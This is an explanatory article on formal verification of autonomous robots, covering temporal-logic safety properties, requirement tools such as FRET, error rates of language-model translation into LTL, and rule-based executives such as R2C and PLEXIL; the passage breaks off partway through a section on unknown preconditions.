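# Formal methods for the safety of autonomous robots, and the role of rule-based executives

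## Robots, safety properties and the kinds of formal check

Formal methods are mathematically based techniques for specifying, designing and checking software. To apply them to a robot, an engineer describes in an exact language how the robot can behave and what it must never do, then uses proof, exhaustive search or automatic monitoring to check the behaviour against those prohibitions. Hardware designers have used formal methods with great success. Robots are harder to check because their software mixes step-by-step decisions with continuous motion and works in surroundings that nobody can describe completely.

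In *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots*, Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues listed questions that no one could settle with the robot architectures of the time, such as whether a nursing robot might start at full throttle while an elderly person leans on it, or whether a service robot might open its gripper while holding a cup of coffee. In both cases, a command that is harmless in one situation is dangerous in another. This makes the *executive*, the software that starts, monitors and stops a robot's actions, a natural place for safety rules. A *rule-based executive* makes these decisions by applying declared conditions and constraints.

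### A rover in three layers

A rover exploring another planet might have wheels, a camera on a pan-tilt unit (a motorised mount that swivels and tips the camera), an antenna for contact with an orbiter, and a drill. Apart from the drill, such a rover resembles Dala, the research rover that Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues used for their experiments in *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* (2013). They expected certification bodies to demand, among other guarantees, that a rover stay still while it communicates or drills.

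Software for such a robot usually comes in layers. *An Architecture for Autonomy* describes a decision level, an execution level and a functional level, and *Cross-Layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (Raïs, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) still describes such three-layer designs as widely used. At the top, the planner turns goals into a plan, such as driving to a rock, drilling into it, photographing the hole and sending the picture when the orbiter passes. The executive receives the plan's actions as requests and decides whether each may start. The functional level senses and moves. On Dala, one functional module reads the laser scanner, another builds an obstacle map from the scans, a third computes a speed that avoids the obstacles, and a fourth drives the wheels at that speed.

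Raïs and colleagues describe how the layers interact during a single action. The planner sends a request, such as to drive ten metres. The executive checks the action's *precondition*, which must hold before the action starts (in their example, the robot is not already moving and the battery is not critical), and the functional level runs its own check. If both checks succeed, the executive starts the functional code. The action then runs until the functional level reports success or failure, the planner interrupts it, or an *invariant* (a condition that must hold throughout the action) is violated.

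Some researchers divide the layers differently. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) describes the middle layer as middleware, the software that carries messages between programs. The bottom layer can be large. *Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Ingrand, 2019) describes a patrol robot whose functional level has nine components and, with its libraries, about 200,000 lines of code. Raïs and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to verify a whole robot at once, so researchers usually check one layer or a simplified model.

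### States, traces and two kinds of property

A *state* records the facts that matter at one moment. If only the wheels (stopped or moving) and the drill (retracted or boring) matter, the rover has four states. A *transition system* adds the possible changes between states. Raïs and colleagues define it as a tuple (Q, q⁰, Σ, T), where Q is a finite set of states, q⁰ is the initial state, Σ is a set of events, and T ⊆ Q × Σ × Q is the set of possible transitions, each consisting of a state, an event and the state that the event can lead to. For the rover, q⁰ is (stopped, retracted) and the events are *start drive*, *stop drive*, *start drill* and *retract drill*.

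Engineers usually model the wheels, drill, camera and antenna as separate small transition systems and let a tool combine them. Each global state of the combined system records the current state of every part. Parts that share an event must take it together, while the others stay as they are. The number of global states can multiply with each added part, a problem called state explosion.

A *trace* is one possible history of the system. The rover might go from (stopped, retracted) to (moving, retracted), back to (stopped, retracted) and on to (stopped, boring): it drove somewhere, halted and drilled. For Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, a property is simply a set of infinite traces, the acceptable ones. (If the rover halts for good, its last state repeats forever.)

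A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. For example, the rover's wheels must never move while the drill is boring. Any trace that violates a safety property does so within a finite stretch, and nothing the rover does afterwards can make that trace acceptable.

A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens. An example for the rover is that every picture its camera takes eventually reaches the orbiter. Tripakis defines L as a liveness property if every finite trace σ has an infinite continuation ρ such that σ·ρ (σ followed by ρ) belongs to L. No finite observation of the rover can prove a violation, because it could still send its pictures later. Adding a deadline turns the example into a safety property, "Every picture reaches the orbiter within two hours", because a picture that has not arrived after two hours proves a violation.

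Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, according to a 1985 theorem that Tripakis cites. To prove the safety part, one looks for an invariant that every event preserves, and to prove the liveness part, a quantity that cannot shrink forever, such as the number of pictures still to send.

Safety properties alone are easy to satisfy, since a rover that never leaves its first state obeys the drill rule. Bensalem and colleagues faced a related problem in 2013, when they added safety constraints to a formal model of Dala's functional level and used that model to control the robot. Every added constraint removes some behaviour, and too many can cause the software to deadlock, with each part waiting for another. They therefore also checked the model for deadlocks before running it.

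### Four uses of a formal property

A model checker searches the reachable states of a transition system for a violation of a given property. It either confirms that the model satisfies the property or returns a counterexample, a trace that leads to the violation. Suppose the rule for driving requires a retracted drill, but somebody forgot the matching rule for drilling. The checker returns a two-step trace, *start drive* then *start drill*, which a developer can use to repair the rule. Luckcuck and colleagues attribute the method's popularity to its automation and to how easy it is to explain "we checked every state" to people with no training in formal methods.

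Deductive proof takes a program or model with its property and yields a chain of logical steps. It does not visit states one by one, so it can cover infinitely many of them. With both rules in place, the proof for the drill is a short induction:

- The initial state is safe, since nothing moves.
- *Start drive* can occur only with the drill retracted, and *start drill* only with the wheels stopped.
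- The other two events only switch something off.

No event leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, so every reachable state is safe. For real programs, tools automate much of the proof. *Safe-ROS* (2025), a paper on a safety architecture for robots in settings such as nuclear sites, describes one such tool, the programming language Dafny. Dafny translates a program into an intermediate language and passes the proof to an automatic solver. If the proof succeeds, it covers all possible executions. A failed proof is less informative than a counterexample, because the program may be wrong or the invariant may only be too weak.

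A run-time monitor checks the stream of events from the running system against a property, without needing a model of the whole robot. Its verdict on the run so far can trigger a log entry, an alarm or a corrective action. A monitor is simpler than the robot and, as Luckcuck and colleagues note, often easier to verify for that reason. However, the verdict applies only to the current run, so it gives no advance assurance about future missions.

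In synthesis, the engineer supplies the property and a model of what the robot and its surroundings can do, and an algorithm computes a plan, a controller or a set of rules that satisfies the property in that model. If none exists, a complete algorithm reports that. Given the four rover events and the drill rule, the algorithm could return the two preconditions that the induction relied on.

A rule-based executive works at run time, like a monitor, but it applies its rules before a command reaches the functional level, so it can prevent violations as well as detect them. Because the rules are compact and formal, engineers can also model-check them or prove properties of them before the mission, or synthesize them instead of writing them by hand.

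### Why testing is not enough

Robot developers already test a great deal, in simulation and in the field. But as Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, quoting the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Each test examines one set of operating conditions, and a complex robot can face far more of these than anyone can try.

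The executive might receive a drill request and find the wheels stopped. If a drive request arrives a few milliseconds later, before the drill has started, the executive finds the drill still retracted, and both commands go through. A test exposes this fault only if the two requests arrive within the same few milliseconds, which might not happen in thousands of missions. A model checker tries every possible ordering, provided that the model represents checking and starting as separate steps. If the model treats them as one indivisible step, the checker misses the fault, as does the induction proof for the drill rule, which makes the same simplification.

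Testing is still necessary. Field tests exercise the real motors and sensors, which a proof about a model does not check. Even low-fidelity simulation finds many bugs. Luckcuck and colleagues cite work by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which such a simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. Those bugs were already known, however, so the figure is weak evidence of how many remained.

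### What a result assumes

Raïs and colleagues show how much the result of a check can depend on the model. Their example robot has one skill, driving, and no way to recharge, so it should not be able to drive forever. They first checked this claim with a very permissive model of the functional level, which allows any sequence of events. The claim failed because nothing in the model drained the battery. It held once they refined the model so that each metre uses two units of charge and driving fails when too little remains. As an alternative, they kept the simple model and checked the weaker claim that if the battery eventually stays critical forever, the robot eventually stops driving for good. This also held, because the precondition blocks new drives when the battery is critical.

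The robot and its executive were the same throughout, but the result of the check changed with what the researchers included in the model or assumed alongside it. The weakened claim usefully makes its assumption explicit, but someone still has to confirm that the real battery behaves that way. These checks also do not extend to the code. Raïs and colleagues leave proving that the abstract models match the implemented layers to future work.

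Formal checks of an executive also assume that the robot's sensors are accurate. The executive acts on a record of the robot's condition, which the sensors keep up to date. If the switch that detects a retracted drill sticks and the record reads "retracted", the precondition for driving is met, and the rover follows its rules but drives off with its drill still in the rock.

The environment is probably the hardest part to describe precisely. Luckcuck and colleagues found that some verification work ignores it, while other work assumes it is static and known in advance, which is often unrealistic. Probabilistic models allow for uncertainty, but an engineer must specify the likelihood of each behaviour, and the model does not cover situations the engineer did not foresee. Combining methods is a partial remedy. For example, some researchers run monitors solely to detect when the assumptions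 behind an earlier proof no longer hold.

### What researchers have used

Two literature surveys give a rough picture of where the effort has gone. Luckcuck and colleagues searched the first five pages of Google Scholar results in May 2018, examined 156 papers from 2007 onwards and kept 63. Luckcuck and Farrell then joined Azaiez and Anisi for a September 2025 survey that extends the period to 2024. Their searches of Google Scholar, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library returned 20,764 results. They removed duplicates and kept only papers that mentioned a formal method, some form of autonomy and a physical platform, which left 428. Further screening and full reading reduced these to 181.

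| | Luckcuck and colleagues, 2007–2018 | Azaiez and colleagues, 2007–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in scope | 63 | 181 |
| Model checking | 32 | 130 |
| Run-time verification or monitoring | 3 | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 3 | 18 |
| Synthesis of plans | no separate count | 17 |
| Synthesis of controllers | no separate count | 15 |
| Combinations of formal methods | 8 | 31 |

A paper can count under more than one heading, so the columns do not add up to their totals. Model checking is the most common method in both surveys, used in about half of the papers in the first and 72% in the second. Run-time verification rises from 5% in the first survey to 13% in the second, and theorem proving from 5% to 10%.

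These differences are not growth rates, because the two surveys cover overlapping periods and used different search terms and sources. Azaiez and colleagues warn that comparing the surveys is not straightforward. They also searched for model checking, theorem proving and run-time verification by name, which may have inflated the counts for all three relative to methods they did not name. The year-by-year counts within the 2025 survey are better evidence of change, and they show a marked increase in run-time verification from 2013 and more theorem proving in recent years. The counts measure what researchers publish, so they do not show which methods work best or what companies use.

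Combinations account for 17% of the papers in the later survey, compared with 13% in the earlier one, but they are still laborious. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), which concerns the structured arguments developers use to justify a system's safety, lists coordinating several verification tools as an open challenge, along with the need for experts to put the claims into formal language.

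Azaiez and colleagues found 31 papers that applied formal methods to at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Such papers have become more frequent since 2018, though no year had more than six. Controller synthesis is noticeably more common among them than in the rest of the literature. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey of learned robot behaviour, reports that the verification methods that check a discrete abstraction of the environment are the most formal but scale worst.

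## Turning a hazard into a formal property

Engineers must identify a hazard before they can express it as a formula. They do this in a hazard analysis, going through the robot's actions one by one and asking how each could go wrong and what harm would follow. Guide words help make the search systematic. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) starts from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress. For the robot's own faults, the analysis used the guide words omission, commission, early, late and value.

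For the rover's *start drive* command, "value" could mean a wrong speed and "omission" a command that never arrives. A command that nobody should have given ("commission") or one that comes before the drill is out ("early") could cause a worse accident by making the rover drive off with its drill in the rock. The analyst records this hazard and writes a requirement that the rover shall not drive while its drill is in the ground.

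### From the sentence to a formula

In this sentence, "drive" could mean that the wheels turn or only that the motors have received a command to turn them. The two drill states used so far, retracted and boring, are also too coarse, because a jammed drill that has stopped spinning is still in the ground. The engineer settles such questions by choosing *atomic propositions*, statements that are either true or false in each state. Two are enough here. *Moving* is true when any wheel turns, and *down* is true from the moment the drill bit touches the ground until the drill is fully retracted.

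*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) links a system to its propositions with a labelling function L: X → 2^AP, which gives the set of propositions from AP that hold in each state in X. A mission in which the rover drives, halts and drills becomes the sequence {moving}, {}, {down}.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for properties of such sequences. It has the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and adds operators for time. The operator G, "globally", means "now and at every later step". The drill requirement becomes

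G ¬(moving ∧ down)

The mission above satisfies this formula. Any sequence that contains the set {moving, down}, at whatever step, violates it.

F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step, and X φ means that it holds at the next step. The earlier requirement that every picture eventually reaches the orbiter is G(picture → F sent). The operator U means "until". The formula ¬down U onsite requires the drill to stay up until the rover reaches a drilling site, and also requires the rover to get there. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, contrast this "strong" until with a "weak" one, W, which drops the second requirement. W is usually the right choice for a hazard, because a rover that breaks down on the way has not endangered its drill.

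### Deadlines, distances and probabilities

The rule might fail anyway, for instance if the drill slips out of its mount during a drive. The wheels should then stop quickly. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) attaches time intervals to the operators, so that F[0,2] means "at some point within the next two time units":

G((moving ∧ down) → F[0,2] ¬moving)

*Verification for space robotics*, by Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, uses the same form for the requirement that an astronaut be back in the habitat within six time units of starting a survey. If time advances in whole steps, F[0,2] ¬moving abbreviates ¬moving ∨ X ¬moving ∨ X X ¬moving, which provers built for LTL can handle. Someone must still choose the length of a step. Under this formula, the rover has two seconds to stop if each step lasts one second, but only 0.2 seconds if each step lasts 100 milliseconds.

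The rover must also keep its distance from boulders, say at least 0.5 m. A proposition such as *clear* would treat 0.51 m and 5 m alike. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) instead lets a formula refer to measured quantities, here the distance d to the nearest boulder in metres:

G (d ≥ 0.5)

STL formulas also have a *robustness value*, a number that shows by how much a run satisfies or violates them. For a comparison d ≥ c, the value at one instant is d − c. G takes the smallest value over time and F the largest. For ∧ it is the smaller of the two parts' values, for ∨ the larger, and ¬ reverses the sign. If the rover measures 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 m as it passes a boulder, the robustness value is

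min(1.2 − 0.5, 0.8 − 0.5, 0.6 − 0.5) = min(0.7, 0.3, 0.1) = 0.1

A positive value means the run satisfies the formula, and a value of 0.1 means each reading could have been off by anything less than 0.1 m without changing the verdict. Had the last reading been 0.4 m, the value would have been −0.1, a violation. The value reflects only the moments when the rover took a reading, so a closer approach between two readings would not show up. It is also harder to interpret when a formula combines distances with speeds, because the units then determine which of the two numbers is smaller.

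Some requirements cannot hold without exception, because brakes occasionally fail. Probabilistic temporal logics such as PCTL* add an operator P with a bound:

P≥1 [ G((moving ∧ down) → P≥0.99 [ F[0,2] ¬moving ]) ]

The inner part of the formula requires that, whenever the drill is down and the wheels are turning, the wheels stop within two seconds with a probability of at least 99%. The outer part requires this condition to hold throughout a mission with probability 1. Checking the formula takes a probabilistic model that includes how often the brakes fail.

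Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, warn against placing the probability bound only at the front of the formula, as in P≥0.99 [ G((moving ∧ down) → F[0,2] ¬moving) ]. If the drill slips in one mission out of 200, a rover whose brakes never work still satisfies this formula, because 99.5% of missions never need the brakes.

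### Requirements in structured English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) spares engineers most of this notation. They write in a restricted English called FRETISH, and the tool generates the formula. A FRETISH sentence has up to seven fields in a fixed order: the scope (a mode of operation), a condition, the component, the word "shall", a probability, a timing and the response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The drill requirement reads:

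`Rover shall always satisfy !(moving & down)`

FRETISH is easy to misread because it looks so much like English. In `Upon down Rover shall immediately satisfy !moving`, "upon" applies only at the step when the condition becomes true, so the rover must be still when the drill touches the ground but may drive off one step later. "Whenever" applies at every step when the condition holds, so it would keep the rover still for as long as the drill is down. The dressing robot has an "upon" requirement to have stopped at the step when it loses track of the user, but that formula alone does not prevent it from moving again before it has found them. "Immediately" means in the same step of the model, which, as Chakraborty and colleagues point out, does not establish zero delay in the physical robot.

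FRET shows a diagram and a written explanation of each requirement and includes a simulator, all of which can expose such slips. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes these aids and uses a second tool to generate run-time monitors from the finished requirements.

For the dressing robot, two researchers spent ten weeks turning 146 requirements from the hazard analysis into 117 distinct FRETISH requirements, with about ten hours of explanation from an expert on the robot. Much of the discussion was about vague words. "Timely" became 5 ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of 0.9. These numbers came from the expert's laboratory experience, and FRET cannot check whether they are right. One recommendation for the hazard of a user blocking the robot's path contained an "and/or" and became three requirements. One of these had the same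 formula as a requirement from a different hazard. The researchers kept both records so that anyone who later changes the formula can see every hazard that depends on it.

The formula with the 0.9 bound probably does not mean what its writers intended. With shortened names, it is P≥1 [ G(collision → P≥0.9 [ detected ]) ], where *collision* stands for a potential collision. The inner bracket contains no time operator, so its probability depends only on the current state, in which the robot either has detected the collision or has not. That probability is therefore always 0 or 1, and the formula requires perfect detection. Mavridou and colleagues describe this effect for any bound wrapped directly around a true-or-false expression. Writing P≥0.9 [ X detected ] would give the robot one step to react and require detection at that step with a probability of at least 0.9.

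FRET can also check whether any implementation could satisfy a whole set of requirements at once. This check exposed a conflict among the dressing robot's requirements. One made the robot confirm a command at the very moment the command was ambiguous or risky, while two others required it to use several input channels first. Other failures pointed to missing assumptions about the robot's initial state, and some checks timed out.

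FRETISH cannot express "for every", as in "every cell on the path is free of obstacles". In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) derived 28 FRETISH requirements for an inspection rover from a hazard analysis. Because of this limit, seven of the 28 needed auxiliary variables and some manual work afterwards.

### Mission patterns

Researchers have collected the recurring forms of robot requirements as *specification patterns*, templates with blanks for the propositions. "Avoid a" is G ¬a, "visit a" is F a, and "visit a, then b" is F(a ∧ F b). Etumi and colleagues applied an existing catalogue of mobile-robot patterns to 116 requirements from the literature on space missions. Some requirements did not fit, so the team added five patterns, for moving through mission phases, transmitting data, reconnecting, staying inside a perimeter and keeping out of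 a zone. The source texts often omitted timing, which the team had to infer from what they knew of the mission.

A pattern supplies the temporal structure, but an engineer can still fill in the blanks incorrectly. The example for staying inside a perimeter concerns SPHERES, small satellites that fly within a two-metre cube inside the International Space Station. Its FRETISH version requires x<2, y<2 and z<2 whenever a satellite moves, which covers only three of the cube's six faces. If coordinates can be negative, a satellite at x = −5 could satisfy the formula while outside the cube.

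### Translation by language models

Language models accept ordinary English without templates. This is attractive because translating by hand is slow and error-prone, and words such as "unless" convey timing only implicitly (*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, 2025). Four studies from 2026 measured how often the resulting formulas are wrong. Schön and colleagues tested current models on three sets of robot instructions and similar sentences. Newcomb and Ochoa used requirements from real software documents and judged the formulas by hand (*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*). Bayat, Ozay and colleagues generated formulas at random and used programs and language models to translate them into English (*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*). *NeuroNL2LTL* presents a specialised translator that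 combines a neural network with grammar rules and automatic repair.

| Study | Test set | Model | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schön and colleagues | 599 commands to a mine rover | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 3.8% |
| | 678 instructions to a mobile robot | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.0% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 11.5% |
| | 1,992 sentences with nested formulas | Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.0% |
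| | | GPT-6 Astra | 26.7% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 software requirements, five attempts each | six models, from GPT 5.2 to GPT 5-mini | 17% to 37% per attempt |
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 sentences from random formulas | five models, from Claude Opus 4.7 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31% to 53% |
| | robot navigation tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | its own test set | its own translator | 72% |

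The test set affects accuracy at least as much as the model does. Claude Opus 5.5 makes about nine times as many errors on nested formulas as on mine-rover commands, which combine at most three familiar patterns and use a fixed list of 36 propositions. A language model also worded those commands, and real operators may word theirs less tidily. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the target formula grows and nests more deeply, while the length of the English sentence matters less. VLTL (2025), an earlier benchmark with only 43 formula templates, reported accuracies of about 95% to 100%. On VLTL's requirements, the five models Bayat and colleagues tested reached 62% to 76%.

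Test sets also contain errors. Bayat and colleagues inspected the sentences that no model had translated correctly and ultimately rewrote 29% of all their paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

Even the lowest error rate is high for safety requirements. If each of the inspection rover's 28 requirements had a 2.8% chance of a wrong translation, independently of the others, the chance of translating all 28 correctly would be 45%.

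A robot also can't use a cloud model without a connection. Schön and colleagues built a small translator that runs on the robot and picks answers to fixed questions ("Must the robot never go to a certain place?") instead of generating text. It always produces a well-formed formula. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, it takes just over a second to translate each mine-rover command and gets 4.6% of the commands wrong.

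The most frequent faults Newcomb and Ochoa recorded were omitted parts of the requirement (32 cases), badly formulated propositions (29) and formulas that can be true when the requirement is violated (23). One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the attempts at it were correct. The drill rule can lead to the same mistake if somebody phrases it as "the rover may drive except while the drill is down". A translator may produce G(¬down → maydrive), which permits driving when the drill is up but doesn't forbid it when the drill is down. Preventing the hazard requires G(down → ¬maydrive).

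Sometimes an English requirement has several readings. "Within ten minutes, reach the rock and avoid the crater" could mean that the robot must avoid the crater for ten minutes, until it reaches the rock, or forever. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a small test in which ChatGPT was asked to list every valid reading of each of five ambiguous sentences. Of the 14 formulas it returned, 11 matched a valid reading, and the main error was applying a condition to the wrong period of time.

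One safeguard is to translate the formula back into English for the user to check. Bayat and colleagues built a system that does this by fixed grammatical rules, without a language model, and computes a controller only after the user confirms the translation. They have not yet measured how many errors users catch this way.

### Wrong formulas that pass every check

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2% of the generated formulas passed automatic checks that they were grammatical, satisfiable by some trace, and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. Experts' formulas can also have the wrong meaning, even after a model checker has confirmed them. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) gives the standard distinction between verification, which compares a product with its specification, and validation, which checks whether it is the right product. A wrong formula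 can pass verification, so engineers need other ways to find it.

A formula is *vacuously true* when its "if" part never becomes true. For example, if a model's preconditions already prevent driving with the drill down, the checker will confirm the deadline formula G((moving ∧ down) → F[0,2] ¬moving) however badly the brakes work. Engineers usually test whether the "if" part can become true by giving the checker G ¬(moving ∧ down) and expecting a counterexample. If none appears, the deadline formula is only vacuously true, so the engineer adds a fault to the model, such as a drill that slips, and checks the deadline again. Engineers can also replace the "then" part with "false". If the formula still holds, the "then" part did not affect the result.

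A correct formula can still leave out a hazard. G ¬(moving ∧ down) holds for a rover that keeps its wheels still but swings the arm that carries the drill, which can also break the drill. Cardoso and colleagues give a rule against a similar hazard for a simulated version of the Mars rover Curiosity, which must not move its arm while it collects soil and rock data. Checking the existing formula will not reveal the missing one, because an absent requirement produces no conflicts or counterexamples. Engineers address this during hazard analysis by applying every guide word to every command, *move arm* as well as *start drive*, and linking each hazard to the formulas that cover it. The links show which listed hazards have no formula, but they cannot reveal a hazard that nobody listed.

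Finally, the propositions may not match the world. Suppose the rule is G(humannearby → ¬moving), and *humannearby* is true when the front camera detects a person within two metres. The rover can reverse into somebody behind it without violating the formula. In a real example, the dressing robot was required to listen for the user's voice while giving spoken feedback, but the formula only made it stop the feedback once it had detected speech, so a robot with a broken microphone would satisfy it. In another of the projects that Farrell and colleagues describe, a spacecraft had to grasp a spent rocket stage, and one requirement was that their positions never be equal. If a position is a single point, such as the centre of a body, the two can collide without violating that requirement.

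The remedy is to use separate propositions for the fact and the sensor reading, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for a potential collision and its detection. The safety rule then refers to the fact, and the link to the sensor becomes a separate assumption, such as G(near → F[0,1] detected), which engineers can test in the field. For a measured distance, the assumption can be a bound on the sensor's error, although learned detectors rarely come with one. If the rover's range sensor may be off by 0.2 m, the reading of 0.6 m could mean a true distance of 0.4 m, so the robustness value of 0.1 was too small to rule out a violation. To guarantee a true distance of at least 0.5 m, the formula must require a reading of at least 0.7 m, and the same three readings then give a robustness value of −0.1.

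## How a rule-based executive permits and blocks actions

A formula such as G ¬(moving ∧ down) describes states that the rover must never enter. An executive has to accept or refuse each request as it arrives. To enforce the formula, it can work out which state a request would lead to and refuse the request if a rule forbids that state. Researchers at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, built several systems on this principle.

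### From rules to a decision diagram

An early version of the LAAS robot architecture used KHEOPS, which Bensalem and colleagues describe as a tool for checking propositional rules in real time. Its programs are sets of production rules that pair conditions with actions, such as "if a drive request arrives and the drill is down, reject the request". KHEOPS builds a decision tree from these rules. Each branching point tests one condition and each leaf gives the actions to take, so the longest path limits the number of tests per decision. This makes the running time easier to predict than that of a simple interpreter, which might go through the rules repeatedly until none applied. The tree can be large, however, since a tree that tests n yes-or-no conditions on every path has 2ⁿ leaves.

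A later LAAS design, R2C, checks requests sent from the decision level to the functional level. Developers write constraints in a language called Ex°GEN, and R2C encodes them in an *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD), essentially a decision tree with the repetition removed. While the robot runs, R2C's state checker tests whether each new request is consistent with the constraints and with what the robot is already doing.

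One of R2C's examples is a camera on a pan-tilt unit. The robot may not take a picture before it has initialised the camera, nor while the pan-tilt unit is moving, unless the resolution is low. The camera has three modes, and each of the two activities (taking a picture and moving the unit) is either on or off. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states, of which the constraints forbid three:

| Camera mode | Neither activity | Moving only | Picture only | Both |
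|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not initialised | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Low resolution | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| High resolution | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

To build the diagram, write p for taking a picture, i for initialised, m for moving and h for high resolution. A state is allowed if

¬p ∨ (i ∧ (¬m ∨ ¬h))

A full decision tree for this formula tests p, i, m and h on every path and has 15 tests and 16 leaves. (Two yes-or-no variables for three modes leave one combination that never occurs, high resolution without initialisation.) "Ordered" means that every path tests the variables in the same order. The tree shrinks if one merges identical subtrees and deletes every test whose two branches lead to the same place. Four tests remain:

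1. Is the camera taking a picture? If not, the state is allowed.
2. Is the camera initialised? If not, the state is forbidden.
3. Is the pan-tilt unit moving? If not, the state is allowed.
4. Is the resolution high? If so, the state is forbidden; otherwise it is allowed.

A lookup tests each variable at most once. For some formulas, though, a bad variable order makes the diagram exponentially larger than a good order would.

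### Which requests need a check

The diagram classifies states, so the executive applies it to the state that each request would produce. This gives a precondition for every request that changes one of the variables:

- *Take a picture* requires an initialised camera and either low resolution or a still pan-tilt unit.
- *Move the pan-tilt unit* requires that no high-resolution picture is in progress.
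- *Switch to high resolution* requires that the robot is not both taking a picture and moving the unit.
- *Reset the camera* requires that no picture is in progress.

An engineer working from the English sentence might write only the first two, since picture-taking and movement are the actions it names. The robot could then set the camera to low resolution, start moving the unit and start a picture, all of which is allowed. If a request to switch to high resolution arrives before the picture is finished, and that request has no precondition, the switch puts the robot in a forbidden state without starting a movement or a picture.

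Requests that only change a setting are easy to overlook because they take almost no time. On Dala, the LAAS rover, the navigation module has one service for driving to a goal and another for setting the speed. If the executive checked the speed limit only at the start of a drive, a later request could raise the speed above the limit.

When a request conflicts with a running activity, the system can either refuse the request or interrupt the activity. In modules built with GenoM, the tool LAAS uses to build its functional modules, a new request stops any running services in the same module that are incompatible with it. Either policy works for the camera, but for the drill, interruption alone would be dangerous because it would leave the bit in the rock.

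R2C's designers, Frédéric Py and Félix Ingrand, set four requirements for such a component, including observability and controllability. Observability means every event that matters to a constraint reaches the component. If the camera loses its settings in a power dip and does not report this, R2C's record still reads "low resolution" and R2C will permit a picture. Controllability means the component can refuse or stop whatever could lead to a forbidden state. R2C can refuse a request to reset the camera, but it cannot stop a voltage drop.

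The cycle time must also have a known upper bound, which is possible because the diagram tests each variable at most once. Finally, the constraints must be verifiable, so that developers can examine them formally before the robot runs. OBDDs help because, for a fixed order of variables, logically equivalent constraints always give the same diagram. Constraints that contradict each other reduce to the single leaf "forbidden", which makes the contradiction easy to detect. LAAS later replaced R2C with BIP, a framework in which the constraints form part of a verifiable model of the whole functional level.

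### Conditions and node states in PLEXIL

R2C's constraints belong to the robot and apply to every plan, whereas the Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL) attaches conditions to the individual steps of a plan. NASA and Carnegie Mellon University developed PLEXIL. The applications in its user guide, PLEXIL (2024), include an automated drill that NASA tested at a crater in the Canadian Arctic and a rover that inspected a larger rover from all sides.

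A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes. Some leaves send commands to the robot or assign values to variables, and the inner nodes group other nodes. Each node can have up to eight conditions, which the guide's overview, PLEXIL (2021), divides into those that control the flow of the plan and those that detect failures:

| Condition | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start | true | the node may start once this is true |
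| Skip | false | if true while the node waits, the node ends without executing |
| Precondition | true | if false at the start, the node fails without executing |
| Invariant | true | if false during execution, the node aborts and fails |
| Exit | false | if true during execution, the node aborts and counts as interrupted |
| End | depends on the node | the node ends once this is true |
| Postcondition | true | if false at the end, the node counts as failed |
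| Repeat | false | if true after a run, the node waits to run again |

The chapter on execution semantics (PLEXIL, 2021) defines seven states for a node. A node that sends a drive command is *inactive* until its parent executes, *waiting* until its start condition is true, and then *executing*. Once its end condition is true, it is *finishing* until the robot acknowledges the command. It then reaches *iteration ended*, from which it either repeats or becomes *finished*. If its invariant becomes false during execution, the node is *failing* while the executive aborts the command and waits for the robot to acknowledge the abort.

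The language reference, PLEXIL (2023), explains that a command node ends by default when the executive receives an acknowledgement, even though the command may still be running. For a drive command, the wheels can still be turning long after the node's state is *finished*. If a rule refers to that state, the node needs an end condition that waits for the drive to complete.

An outside event, such as a timer or a new sensor value, starts an execution cycle. The executive finds every node whose conditions permit a change of state and makes all these changes simultaneously. This *micro step* affects only the executive's own data. The executive repeats micro steps until no node can change or there is an assignment to perform or a command to send, which ends the *macro step*. It then carries out any pending assignments and commands, and starts another macro step if they have made further changes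 possible.

### An unknown precondition does not block

PLEXIL expressions can be true, false or unknown. A variable is unknown until it receives a value, and a lookup, which reads a sensor, returns unknown if it fails. A comparison that uses an unknown value is also unknown, so `battery > 20` is unknown if the battery reading is missing.

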